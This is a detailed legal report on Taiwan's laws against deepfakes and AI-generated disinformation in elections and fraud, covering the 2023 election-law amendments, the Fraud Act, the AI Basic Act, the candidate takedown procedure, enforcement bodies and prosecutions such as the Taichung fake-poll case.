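# Taiwan's laws against deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in elections and fraud

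## The laws on AI fakes and the bodies that enforce them

Taiwan has no single law on deepfakes. Its legislature has added rules about them to statutes on elections, fraud and sexual offences. A framework law on artificial intelligence, the AI Basic Act, has also been in force since January 2026. In everyday use, a deepfake is a video, picture or recording generated or altered with software so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The statutes use narrower definitions.

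### Why Taiwan legislated

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its own territory, and runs long campaigns to shape what Taiwanese voters think. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, counted about 2.16 million items of what it calls controversial information in 2024, up from about 1.33 million in 2023, though the count includes far more than deepfakes. Tools that could cheaply clone a face or a voice were spreading as the January 2024 presidential election approached. In *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, Lin (2026) attributes the 2023 election-law amendments to the fear that someone would use these tools against the candidates.

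The other pressure was fraud, including social media advertisements that used celebrities' faces to sell investments that did not exist. The government's anti-fraud dashboard showed losses of NT$164.3 billion (about US$5 billion) over two years, according to *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, a news report by the Taiwanese television network 三立新聞網. This total, too, covers all fraud, whether or not it involved a faked face.

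### The laws in order of time

| Date | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Criminal Code, Article 319-4 | Punishes people who make fake sexual images of someone else in order to spread them. |
| May 2023 | Criminal Code, Article 339-4 | Raises the sentence for fraud when the fraudster uses a deepfake. |
| 9 June 2023 | Amendments to the election laws | Give candidates a way to have deepfakes of themselves taken down, and set heavier sentences for people who spread them. |
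| 31 July 2024 | Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act (the Fraud Act) | Makes large online advertising platforms verify advertisers, disclose AI-generated likenesses and remove scam advertisements. |
| 14 January 2026 | AI Basic Act | Sets principles for the government's handling of AI and assigns tasks to government bodies. |

"The election laws" are the Public Officials Election and Recall Act, which governs legislative and local elections, and the Presidential and Vice Presidential Election and Recall Act. The government drafted the deepfake amendments to both in December 2022, the legislature passed them in May 2023, and the president promulgated them on 9 June, seven months before the presidential vote. Both laws also govern recalls, which are votes on whether to remove an elected official before the term ends, and the deepfake rules protect the parties to a recall the same way they protect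 candidates.

### What the law counts as a deepfake

Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act defines a deepfake as content that is made by computer synthesis or another technological method, shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did, and could make others believe it is real. In the English wording Lin quotes, the content "convincingly performs speech and actions that are not those of the actual person."

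This definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a recording spliced by hand in an ordinary sound editor can qualify. A genuine clip with a false caption cannot, because the words in it are the person's own. A crude cartoon that would fool nobody cannot qualify either. Most disputes will probably be about whether a clip could pass as real. Lin objects that the article gives no objective standard for deciding this and leaves the judgment to the police instead of a court.

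A case from July 2026 shows how awkward the judgment can be. Wei Chun-yu, who makes satirical videos and once held a post in the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, released a short video about contaminated cooking oil. The narrator, whose voice is nearly indistinguishable from President Lai Ching-te's, introduces itself as benzopyrene, the carcinogen in the oil. The police found signs that the narration was AI-generated, so it was technically a fake of Lai's voice, but few listeners would conclude that the president had really called himself a carcinogen. According to Lin, the Interior Ministry mentioned possible forgery, defamation and breaches of personal-data law. Lai could not have used the removal procedure in any case, because he was not a candidate.

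The Criminal Code defines fakes a little differently from the election laws. *台灣八月法律即時新聞觀察* (陳, 2026), a lawyer's column on AI and criminal liability, sets out the Code's clauses on fraud and sexual images. The fraud clause covers false images, sounds or electronic records of another person, also made by computer synthesis or other technology. It doesn't separately require that they be convincing, because deceiving the victim is already part of fraud. The test in the clause on sexual images is whether the image could cause harm. Publishing an obviously fake sexual image may therefore be a crime under the Criminal Code even though the image would not meet the election laws' definition.

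### Who enforces what

The Central Election Commission (CEC) runs national elections. By law it receives a copy of every removal request that a candidate sends to a platform, and it fines platforms that ignore a valid one.

The Ministry of the Interior oversees the police, who do the technical work. A candidate who suspects a deepfake asks the police to examine it, and the Criminal Investigation Bureau, the national police's central body for criminal investigation and forensics, carries out the examination. The police also look for false information more generally. In July 2026 the ministry reported to the legislature that the National Police Agency had told every police department to set up a unit to pursue malicious, false and harmful content. *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞 徐欣瑩憂恐動搖年底選舉* (李, 2026) reports that Hsu Hsin-ying, a KMT legislator then running for Hsinchu County magistrate, criticized the arrangement.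 Hsu argued that local officers cannot settle within hours what prosecutors and judges need months to decide, and that a rush of requests in the last week of a campaign could overwhelm the Criminal Investigation Bureau, because only it has the software for examining deepfakes. Hsu had an obvious stake in the matter as a candidate and a member of the opposition, but the concern about capacity does not depend on that, since thousands of people stand in Taiwan's local elections and one bureau serves them all.

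Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and they can open a case during the campaign. Before the November 2026 local elections, the Yunlin County prosecutors' office opened one over AI-made videos about the private life of Liu Chien-kuo, a candidate there, and warned that the maximum sentence was seven years, as 三立新聞網's *AI深偽造假「劉建國情史」網路瘋傳！雲檢要查了* reported.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) supervises online advertising platforms under the Fraud Act and runs a website where the public can report online scams. By July 2026 the site had received more than a million reports, and MODA and other ministries had got over 500,000 scam messages taken down at a cost of about NT$111 each, according to *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026), a report by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA.

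The National Science and Technology Council, which plans and funds research, is the lead authority for the AI Basic Act but has no part in enforcing the laws on AI fakes.

Which of these bodies acts depends on the fake's purpose, and hardly at all on how someone made it. Suppose a paid advertisement shows a mayoral candidate recommending a fraudulent investment scheme. The candidate can ask the police to examine the advertisement and then ask the platform to act, with the CEC's backing. MODA can pursue the platform over the advertisement. Prosecutors can charge the swindler with fraud, and perhaps with an election offence if the purpose was also to damage the candidate.

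### The AI Basic Act

The legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, according to MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* ("Fundamental" and "Basic" translate the same Chinese word). Lai promulgated it on 14 January 2026, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, and it came into force the same day. The official Chinese text, the Presidential Office's (總統府) *人工智慧基本法* (2026), has twenty short articles.

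Nearly all of the act's provisions are addressed to the government. Article 2 names the National Science and Technology Council as the central authority but assigns any matter within another body's field to that body. Article 4 sets out seven principles the government must follow when promoting AI. The principles, shortened from MODA's English summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, are human autonomy, transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security, and sustainable development that improves people's lives.

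Two of the principles in Article 4 bear on deepfakes. Human autonomy includes respect for personality rights, which protect a person's name, likeness and reputation. Transparency includes the Act's general labelling provision, that AI output should carry appropriate disclosure or marking so that people can assess the risks. Article 4 does not specify who must attach the label, what it must look like or what happens if it is missing. A company that publishes an unlabelled AI video does not break Article 4, because the article guides public policy and does not regulate publishers.

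Article 5 comes closest to addressing disinformation. Under it, the government is to avoid uses of AI that violate the relevant laws by harming people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, by damaging social order or national security, or by involving bias, discrimination, false advertising, or misleading or fabricated information. Because the article covers fabricated information only when another law already forbids it, it does not make any previously legal deepfake illegal.

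The Act contains no fines, no prison terms and no right for a victim to sue. Li and Hsiung conclude in *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation from the law firm White & Case, that it imposes no obligations on the private sector. The second paragraph of Article 5 says that AI products must carry clear notices or warnings if an authority, after consulting MODA, has judged them to be high-risk. A company has no duty under this provision until the authority makes that judgment and requires the warning.

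The Act leaves the existing statutes in place. Article 1 provides that other laws govern whatever the Act does not cover. Article 16 requires authorities that find the harms listed in Article 5 to restrict or prohibit the AI use in question, but they must do so according to law, which means that they need a power from another statute. When a candidate's face appears in a fake video, the police, the CEC and the prosecutors work from the election laws, as they did before 2026.

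Article 11 could in principle have the opposite effect. Where rules on AI conflict with other rules, officials are to favour the reading that promotes new technology and services, as long as it respects the seven principles. A platform or an AI company might cite this against a strict reading of a takedown duty. The argument looks weak for deepfakes of real people, because respect for personality rights is one of the principles.

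### MODA's risk framework and its labelling plan

Article 16 also gives MODA the job of drawing up a risk classification framework, which the other authorities follow when they write rules for their own fields. MODA released the first version on 7 July 2026. MODA's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) lists twenty types of risk, two of which name deepfakes. One is fraud and the abuse of deepfake technology. The other, listed under cognitive warfare, is the use of generative AI, automated accounts and deepfakes to interfere with public debate, elections and policy-making.

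The framework has four steps: an authority lists how its field uses AI, identifies which of the twenty risks arise, assesses how serious each one is, and responds. In the assessment it must ignore existing laws and consider only whether the use could cause serious harm to national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. It then lists the existing laws and rates their coverage as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent. If the Interior Ministry applied this procedure to candidate deepfakes, it would almost certainly find the potential for serious harm. It would then have to judge how well the 2023 amendments deal with that harm and consider new measures for any gaps. The measures MODA suggests include a requirement to disclose content made with generative AI or deepfake technology.

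The Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework binds government bodies. In a law firm's note, *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, Tseng and Cheng describe it as a common guideline for the authorities in charge of each sector. It does not create any offences or set deadlines for platforms.

MODA has so far relied on persuasion to get AI-generated images labelled. During 2026 it met Meta, Google and the messaging company LINE to discuss a three-layer scheme, which Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026) described in October. First, platforms would give uploaders a box to tick for AI-generated images. Second, if the uploader left it empty, the platform would look for the invisible markers that most AI tools embed in their output and add the label itself. Third, the government, users and the people depicted could report images that were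 still unlabelled, including files stripped of their markers. MODA does not prescribe the label's size or position but wants viewers to see it easily; it had objected that YouTube's notice stayed hidden until the viewer opened the full video description. According to the ministry, Google was moving fastest, while Meta was still making technical changes. LINE would start with advertisements and other public content, because labelling private chats would intrude on them. This leaves a sizeable gap for elections, since the Yunlin videos spread through local chat groups.

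### The review of existing laws

Article 18 gives the government until January 2028, two years after the Act took effect, to review its laws and to amend, repeal or add to them where they conflict with the Act or leave gaps. In the meantime, where existing law has no rule, the responsible ministry is to consult the National Science and Technology Council and apply the Act directly. This stopgap has limited use in criminal matters, because Article 1 of the Criminal Code allows the state to punish only conduct that was expressly punishable by statute when it occurred.

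The work began in 2026. In May the cabinet announced the national AI committee that Article 6 calls for, headed by the premier. Chung (2026), in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*, reported that government agencies were to assess the risks of their own AI use by July and adopt internal rules within a year, and that authorities overseeing businesses must have their regulatory measures in place before January 2028. The announcement did not single out the election laws or the Fraud Act, though the duty in Article 18 covers both.

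The legislature had also attached a resolution to the Act calling for assessments of AI's impact on children, human rights and gender. In all three reports, experts ranked deepfakes among the top three risks and recommended giving them priority, according to CNA's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026). MODA's human-rights report, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, nevertheless takes the position that existing statutes still apply when AI is involved and that it creates no legal vacuum. Its report on children, *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告*, takes the same position and cites the Criminal Code as an example.

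On 4 August 2026 the legislature linked the fraud and election laws by adding convictions under the Fraud Act to the offences that bar a person from running for president or vice president, as Focus Taiwan's *Amendment adds to offenses disqualifying a run for president* (2026) reported. In October, eight weeks before the local elections, Lin was still calling for changes to the deepfake rules themselves. A review of those rules that took the full two years would finish too late to help candidates in the next presidential election, due in early 2028.

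## Getting a deepfake of a candidate taken down

Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act lets a candidate force a deepfake off the air or off a platform, and Article 47-3 of the presidential act contains the same rules. The police first confirm that the clip is a deepfake. The candidate then sends the police finding to the company that carries the clip, which has two days to act. By May 2026, three years after the legislature passed these rules, the CEC had received no requests under them.

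### Who can apply, and when

Candidates and prospective candidates can apply to have deepfakes taken down, as can the official facing a recall vote and the person leading the recall proposal. They can act only against deepfakes of themselves, so a candidate has no remedy against one that flatters a rival. A party cannot apply on behalf of its nominee.

The drafters' notes to the presidential act limit the term "prospective candidate" to people who have permission from the Control Yuan, the state watchdog, to open an account for political donations. Anyone who then fails to register as a candidate loses the protection.

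The application period opens on the day the election notice is published and closes on the day before polling. In a recall, it opens when the authorities declare the recall case valid. The CEC published the notice for the local elections of 28 November 2026 on 20 August, according to Focus Taiwan's *CEC announces Nov. 28 election of 11,051 local officials* (2026), so candidates for those 11,051 posts had 100 days to apply, from 20 August to 27 November. Lin puts the usual range at 40 to 120 days before a vote.

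The fake must also have appeared on radio, television or the internet, so the article does not cover printed leaflets. It is less clear whether a clip shared only in a closed chat group counts as published on the internet.

### The police examination

The candidate fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police to examine the clip. Article 51-3 leaves the Interior Ministry to set the fee, the accepted file formats and the required contents of the police document. The article gives the platform a deadline but sets none for the police examination. This is a serious omission during a campaign, because the candidate can do nothing more under this procedure until the police have finished.

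Candidates may also start their application in the wrong place. Hsu Hsin-ying, the legislator who warned of a backlog at the Criminal Investigation Bureau, told the ministry that candidates would naturally go to their local police station first, 李 reported.

Nobody can appeal against the result. The drafters' notes classify the police reply as a notification of fact, and Taiwanese law allows administrative appeals only against decisions with legal effects of their own. If the police cannot confirm that a clip is fake, the candidate has no way to challenge them. The person who posted the clip is in a similar position if the police do confirm it, since the article gives that person no hearing at any stage. A platform could presumably contest a fine, but by then the clip would probably no longer matter.

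### The request and the two-day deadline

If the police find that the material is a deepfake, the candidate writes to the broadcaster or platform, encloses the police document and sends a copy to the election commission running the contest. The CEC is in charge of elections for mayors, county magistrates and councillors. City and county commissions are in charge of township and village contests, so the CEC might never receive a copy of a village candidate's request.

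The company must act within two days of receiving the request. A broadcaster must stop airing the clip, while a platform must either restrict access to it or remove it. The article does not make clear whether one request covers every copy on a platform or only the posts the candidate lists. Copies on another company's platform require a separate request.

For six months from the date of the request, the company must also keep the clip or page, usage logs and the details of anyone who commissioned its publication. If a lawsuit follows, it must keep the material until three months after the final judgment. The drafters added this duty to help investigators find out who spread the fake.

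Article 110 sets the penalties. A company that leaves the clip up faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$6,000 to US$300,000) and an order to comply. The commission can fine it again if it still doesn't take the clip down. The fine for failing to keep the records is NT$200,000 to NT$2 million or, if the clip was an advertisement, twice the price of the advertisement.

A Taiwanese commission has little power over foreign websites whose companies have no presence on the island. For these sites, the drafters planned to copy the method Taiwan uses against scam calls from abroad. Internet access providers would add a clause to their standard contracts allowing them to cut off access.

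### A fake posted four days before the vote

If a fake of a mayoral candidate had appeared on Tuesday 24 November 2026, four days before polling, and the candidate had applied to the police the same day, the deadline for removing it would have depended on how long the examination took. The table assumes the candidate sends the request as soon as the finding arrives. It counts the two days from the day after receipt, which is the general rule in Taiwanese administrative law. The election laws do not extend a deadline that falls on a weekend.

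| Police finding and request to the platform | Platform's deadline | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 25 November | End of Friday 27 November | The clip is down before polling day. |
| Thursday 26 November | End of Saturday 28 November | The clip can lawfully stay up while people vote. |
| Friday 27 November | End of Sunday 29 November | The deadline falls after the vote. |

The police would thus have about a day, or only hours if the fake were posted on the Wednesday. Fakes could realistically appear this late. Chien's *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert* reports that, before the January 2024 elections, prosecutors expected political disinformation to increase significantly between seven and three days before the vote. The fine does little to help, because a platform that missed a Friday deadline would pay only after the vote.

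Clips also spread much faster than this timetable. On 30 October 2026, a fake recording circulated that targeted Puma Shen, the Taipei mayoral candidate of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). Prosecutors later indicted a man who, they said, found it on Facebook at about midnight and had reposted it on Threads by 12:30 a.m. (詹, 2026, *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年*).

### No recorded requests

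The CEC confirmed that it had received no requests as of May 2026, after Lin urged its open-data advisory group to publish the number. Taiwanese newspapers repeated the figure in late September. By then, the procedure had been available for the presidential and legislative elections of January 2024 and the 2025 recall votes against legislators.

At least one campaign tried to use the law in 2026. On 10 September the team of Chen Su-yueh, the DPP's candidate for Changhua County magistrate, announced that someone had used AI to alter campaign footage so that Chen appeared to say things Chen had never said, and was paying to run it as an ad on Facebook and Threads. According to Newtalk, the team had reported the clips to the police and was demanding that the platforms remove them within two days under the Act. Newtalk mentions no police finding, and the two-day deadline does not start without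 one. This may be why the September reports do not reflect Chen's demand, though the newspapers may also have been repeating the figure from May.

The Interior Ministry kept promoting the procedure. After the fake recording of Shen appeared, Interior Minister Liu Shih-fang urged candidates to send suspicious clips to the police and promised that clips would be removed within two days of being found fake, according to 三立新聞網. On 3 December, five days after the vote, the ministry announced that the police had identified 21 deepfakes during the campaign, 13 of them involving the election law (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). This count covers fakes the police dealt with and does not show whether any candidate completed the removal procedure in the 2026 campaign.

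### The Ko recording and the Cheng video

Lin blames the law's lack of use partly on its narrow scope. It protects few people, and only for a few months, while foreign influence campaigns run all year. Lin's example is a recording of Ko Wen-je, the Taiwan People's Party's presidential candidate in 2024.

In mid-August 2023, while Lai Ching-te, then vice president, was visiting Paraguay, several Taiwanese newsrooms received an email offering Ko's inside story of Lai's trip to the United States. Attached was a 58-second recording, supposedly from an internal party meeting, in which a voice much like Ko's claimed that Lai's supporters abroad were getting 800 dollars each to turn out. The sentences were broken and barely logical. Ko's party immediately called the recording a fake and reported it to the authorities. On 25 August the Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau announced that its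 detection software rated the recording as very probably a deepfake, according to *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023), a guide from 台灣事實查核中心, Taiwan's main fact-checking organisation.

The recording appeared about five months before the vote, earlier than even the longest period Lin gives, so Ko could not have used the procedure, as Lin says. An earlier opening date would not have been enough, because the recording reached newsrooms by email and Article 51-3 applies only once someone has broadcast a clip or put it online. The Investigation Bureau's announcement also came more than a week after the recording surfaced. The bureau may have reached its conclusion sooner, but a delay that long in the last week of a campaign would make the procedure useless.

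Lin's other main explanation is that the police may be unable to determine whether a video is a deepfake. In late 2023 a video circulated that purportedly showed Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. The police said they could not conclusively establish that it was fake. Detection software can estimate how likely a clip is to be synthetic, but Article 51-3 requires a finding that it is a deepfake. If the result is inconclusive, the clip stays online, and opponents may cite the result as a sign that the clip is real. A candidate who may well get such a result has a reason not to apply.

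The Cheng case is an imperfect test of the removal procedure because Cheng was not standing in the January 2024 election and so could not have applied. It does show a limit of the technology. It also shows why the law requires proof. Without that requirement, a politician could have a genuine but embarrassing video removed by calling it a fake.

Lin's account fits the 2026 campaign less well. The fake recording of Shen and the videos about Liu Chien-kuo in Yunlin both depicted people running for office and circulated within the 100 days. Chen's case met the same conditions. If these candidates did not complete the procedure, its narrow scope cannot be the reason. The fee, the wait for the police and the availability of quicker routes look like better explanations, though none of the campaigns has publicly given its reasons.

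The number of fakes may matter too. A joint investigation by BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, found that a network linked to China had released more than 500 fake videos aimed at the DPP within a year (洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*). The videos drew tens of millions of views, more than half of them in the four months before the vote, so much of the audience probably watched while the procedure was open. But President Lai and former president Tsai Ing-wen, two of the network's main targets, were not candidates, and Shen, who was, would have needed a separate police finding for each clip. The network also made videos favourable to some KMT candidates. Only those candidates could have asked for the removal of these videos, and they had little reason to.

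### The free-speech case for a narrow procedure

Lin, who wants the law reformed, accepts that its drafters made it narrow on purpose. Since the 1990s, Taiwan's free-speech protections have borrowed heavily from American constitutional law, and American courts have been hostile to broader rules. California's AB 2839 would have let candidates, election officials and any voter who received a deceptive deepfake sue the people who spread it. A federal judge blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 on free-speech grounds. The same judge stopped a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed.

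Taiwan's version avoids much of this conflict. Only the person depicted can object, so activists cannot flood platforms with complaints about clips they dislike. The police, rather than the platform, judge whether a clip is real, which reduces the platform's temptation to delete anything controversial to avoid a fine. Taiwan's procedure has never faced a constitutional challenge, but no case has arisen that could lead to one.

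The case for restraint became stronger in 2026, when the KMT accused the government of selective enforcement over the satirical video of President Lai's voice. The police answer to a minister, and Article 51-3 obliges platforms to act on their findings. Their power would increase if the law covered a longer period and protected more people. A court could check that power, but a judge would need to rule within hours for the remedy to be useful.

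The procedure protects speech by letting only the depicted person apply and by requiring proof, but the fee and the open-ended examination mostly slow down candidates with valid complaints. The legislature could set a deadline for the police, or waive the fee in the last two weeks of a campaign, without exposing any more speech to removal.

### The informal routes

The authorities were relying on direct contact with platforms well before the first election under the new rules. In September 2023 the Investigation Bureau announced that it had software to detect deepfakes and could get them taken down within 48 hours, according to FTV News' *Investigation Bureau cracks down on deepfakes ahead of 2024 election* (2023). This matches the statutory deadline, and a candidate does not have to send the platform anything.

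The CEC also complained to platforms. Around the January 2024 vote, it sent TikTok 105 complaints, 10 before polling day and 95 after. TikTok had removed 54 of the posts by the time the figures came out. The totals do not separate deepfakes from other posts. The removal procedure could not have helped with most of these complaints, because it closes to new applications on the eve of the vote.

Prosecutors made the informal route more organised for the 2026 elections. On 3 June, Hsu Hsi-hsiang, the acting prosecutor general, ordered every district prosecutors' office to set up a centre for major disinformation, with the Taipei office handling deepfakes of national importance. According to Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026), a centre can issue a public correction or notify a platform that it should remove a clip. It can also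 ask the Criminal Investigation Bureau to have a website's domain name disabled, which involves the body that manages Taiwan's domain names.

The prosecutors did not mean to replace the statutory procedure. Their office stressed that candidates are primarily responsible for getting fakes of themselves removed and must pay the Criminal Investigation Bureau for the examination. The CEC offers a removal request form on its website and has drawn up flowcharts for police and prosecutors to use when guiding candidates through the steps. In November the police were still advising people to apply for an examination and seek removal through a reporting network, according to 三立新聞網's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026).

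A candidate with a choice will probably still prefer the prosecutors, because their centres can send a notice without an application from the candidate and they can look for the person behind the clip at the same time. But a company that ignores a prosecutor's notice cannot be fined under Article 110, which applies only to companies that ignore a candidate's request backed by a police finding. On 3 December the Interior Ministry acknowledged that the current law could be improved and promised to study a compulsory takedown mechanism with other ministries, 三立新聞網 reported.

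### Who may pay for campaign advertisements

When a fake runs as a paid advertisement, as Chen's team alleged, other parts of the 2023 amendments may also apply. These cover newspapers, broadcasters and online services, and they don't require a police finding. The drafters' notes count content as campaign advertising if someone pays to publish or promote it, including on social networks and search engines, but exclude posts that people publish without being paid.

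Article 51 requires campaign advertisements to identify who placed them and who paid for them. Article 51-1 bars media companies from accepting campaign advertisements, directly or through intermediaries, from people or organisations from abroad, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The ban also covers organisations made up mainly of such people. The company must check who the client is, and an agent must supply the client's signed declaration that the ban does not apply. The drafters modelled this on the existing ban on political donations from the same sources, because those sources could otherwise have easily avoided it by buying advertisements.

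Article 51-2 requires the company to keep the advertisement, the audience settings and the declaration for four years, compared with six months for a deepfake that a candidate has reported. A company that accepts a banned client or fails to keep these records faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million, or twice the price of the advertisement.

These rules help investigators trace a deepfake that someone has paid to promote. They set no deadline for platforms to remove it, whereas the Fraud Act gives platforms 24 hours to remove a scam advertisement. The rules also do not cover clips that spread through unpaid posts.

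## Prosecuting people who spread fakes about candidates

To charge someone who spreads a fake about a candidate, prosecutors use Article 104 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act or Article 90 of the presidential act, which has the same wording. Each article already contained a false-statement offence, and the 2023 amendments added a deepfake offence. Courts have convicted people of the false-statement offence, but it is unclear whether they have convicted anyone of the deepfake offence. Prosecutors brought at least one case in 2026 that appears to fit the deepfake offence.

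### What prosecutors must prove

The false-statement offence requires intent to get a candidate elected or defeated, or to make a recall succeed or fail. The accused must have spread, in any medium, a rumour or falsehood that could harm the public or another person. The maximum sentence is five years.

The accused must also have known that the story was false. *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究*, a 2023 guide from the Supreme Prosecutors' Office's research centre (最高檢察署法學研究中心), cites a Supreme Court ruling that people who spread a false story on reasonable suspicion lack criminal intent. People who repost a convincing deepfake can therefore be harder to prosecute than those who repost a crude one, because they can more plausibly claim to have believed it.

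However, a reposter cannot ignore warning signs. A 2019 guide from Keelung's city government summarises a 2017 Supreme Court ruling on when people have good reason to believe a damaging claim. They must check more carefully if the claim would do serious damage or spread widely, or if its source is unreliable, but may check less if the matter is urgent or important to the public. A shocking clip from an anonymous account two days before a vote meets nearly all of these conditions, some calling for more checking and others for less, so the outcome of a case would be hard to predict.

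Harm is easier to prove because prosecutors only have to show a danger of harm, whether or not the fake changed any votes or who won.

A person commits the deepfake offence by committing the false-statement offence through showing people a deepfake of the candidate, the official facing recall or the leader of the recall proposal. A fake newsreader accusing a candidate of corruption would be covered only by the false-statement offence, because the candidate does not appear to speak or act. The research centre explains that deepfakes carry a heavier sentence because the public can hardly tell them from genuine recordings, which makes them more dangerous than a rumour told by a third party. Article 104 does not define a deepfake, so prosecutors use the definition in the removal procedure. Someone who makes a deepfake without showing it to anybody does not commit the offence.

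The research centre interprets the offence narrowly when candidates lie about themselves. The guide's example is Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who said while running for president of the Philippines in 2022 that the family's wealth came from gold that clients had paid Marcos's father. The centre considers this self-defence, which the offence covers only if the speaker also means to defeat a rival. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with Article 104, which expressly includes falsehoods meant to get a candidate elected. It also leaves some doubt about whether the offence covers deepfakes that flatter a candidate.

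### How long the sentences can be

The maximum prison sentence rises from five years to seven if the falsehood is a deepfake of the candidate. If the offender meant to make money, the court increases the sentence by up to half, to a maximum of ten and a half years for a deepfake, and may add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about US$60,000 to US$300,000).

The Anti-Infiltration Act allows a further increase in the penalty of up to half for people who commit election offences on the instructions of an "infiltration source", or with its funding. The term covers hostile foreign governments, the organisations they control and the people those organisations send. The Taichung branch of the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院臺中分院) applied this increase on top of the one for profit in a 2025 judgment, *113年度選上訴字第16號*. The last column of the table combines the increases in the same way.

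| Offence | Basic maximum | For profit | For profit and for an infiltration source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-statement offence | 5 years | 7 years 6 months | 11 years 3 months |
| Deepfake offence | 7 years | 10 years 6 months | 15 years 9 months |

A court that imposes a prison term under the presidential act must also take away the offender's civil rights for one to ten years, which bars them from standing for office. But spreading a deepfake is not among the offences that let prosecutors, the election commission or a rival sue to void a winner's election. A losing candidate would have to argue on a separate ground, that the deepfake was an illegal means of obstructing their campaign.

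### The 2024 elections

Shortly before the January 2024 vote, prosecutors were investigating 2,938 suspected election offences with 3,125 defendants, according to Chien and Chin's *Prosecutor reveals election interference*. Only 290 of these were disinformation cases, and it is unclear how many of those involved deepfakes. About 1,300 cases involved gambling on the results, and 96 came under the Anti-Infiltration Act, including one over free trips to China for local officials.

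An early case that might have fallen under the deepfake offence involved a sex video that appeared to show Lo Chih-cheng, a DPP legislator seeking re-election. Focus Taiwan's *DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024) reported that Lo called the video a deepfake on 3 January, ten days before the vote. If Lo was right, anyone who knowingly spread it to prevent Lo's re-election could have faced up to seven years in prison. It is unclear whether investigators confirmed the claim or charged anyone.

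A case in Taichung did end in convictions, but it did not involve AI. In October 2023, the journalist Lin Hsien-yuan hired Su Yun-hua, a retired business professor, to produce ten polls on the presidential race. The trial court found that Su never carried out the surveys (臺灣臺中地方法院, *113年度選訴字第1號*). For the poll published on 3 December, Su took photographs and chatted with people at railway stations. Su wrote down figures for the next two after looking at other companies' polls. Each published report claimed at least 900 interviews.

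Lin Hsien-yuan changed the last two sets of figures to favour Hou Yu-ih, the KMT's candidate. In Su's final set, Hou's ticket had 31.05%, behind Lai's 32.19%. Lin Jingdong, a senior employee of a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party's committee in Fujian province, replied to these figures with "+3". Lin Hsien-yuan added two points, which put Hou in the lead, and published the result on 20 December. The judges concluded that the polls were meant to persuade opposition voters to give up on Ko Wen-je, who was in third place. Lai won the election by more than six points.

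In August 2024 the trial court convicted both defendants of the false-statement offence and sentenced Lin Hsien-yuan to six months and Su to four. A company-law offence brought Lin Hsien-yuan's total to eight months. Both could pay NT$1,000 a day instead of going to prison. The judges found no proof of a profit motive, because the two had signed an agreement that Su would work for free. They also accepted that Lin Hsien-yuan might not have known about Lin Jingdong's links to the Communist Party, since the newspaper played down politics and Taiwan had admitted Lin Jingdong as a visiting reporter.

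The appeal court disagreed on both points in February 2025 and raised the sentences for the election offence to nine months and six months. It did not believe that Su, who had no staff or equipment, would pay for ten polls as a favour to a former student. Su had told investigators that Lin Hsien-yuan once mentioned NT$150,000 per poll. Ten polls at that price would cost NT$1.5 million, the same amount as an IOU that Lin Hsien-yuan had signed. Lin Hsien-yuan had also urged Su to finish the series so that they could request payment, and later called this a typing error.

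To establish the Chinese connection, the court relied on a tapped phone call in which Lin Hsien-yuan said Lin Jingdong often reported to Beijing. Su had seen news reports linking Lin Hsien-yuan's outlet to Chinese infiltration but carried on, so the court held that Su had at least foreseen who was behind the project.

Part of the evidence for profit looks weak. The court cited a transfer of 2,000 yuan (about US$280) from Lin Jingdong, but a message sent with the money referred to two earlier articles about Jimei, a district of Xiamen. The court reproduced the message in an appendix but did not discuss it. It also found no proof that either defendant was paid for the polls, though the law requires only an intention to profit.

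The court suspended both of the higher sentences. It ordered Lin Hsien-yuan to pay NT$300,000 and do 80 hours of community service, and Su to pay NT$200,000. Under the first judgment, Lin Hsien-yuan could have avoided prison by paying about NT$240,000.

### When a person becomes a candidate

Prosecutors had also charged Su over five earlier polls, published between 13 October and 13 November 2023, and Lin Hsien-yuan over one of them. Neither court convicted them on these charges, because nobody had registered to run for president when the polls were published. The three tickets registered on 21 and 24 November.

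Since Supreme Court rulings in 2001 and 2002, the law has usually applied from the time a candidate registers. A 2000 ruling had applied it only from the start of the official campaign period, which lasts 28 days in a presidential election and 10 in a legislative election. The research centre warns that the later start would let people spread smears before the campaign period without breaking this law.

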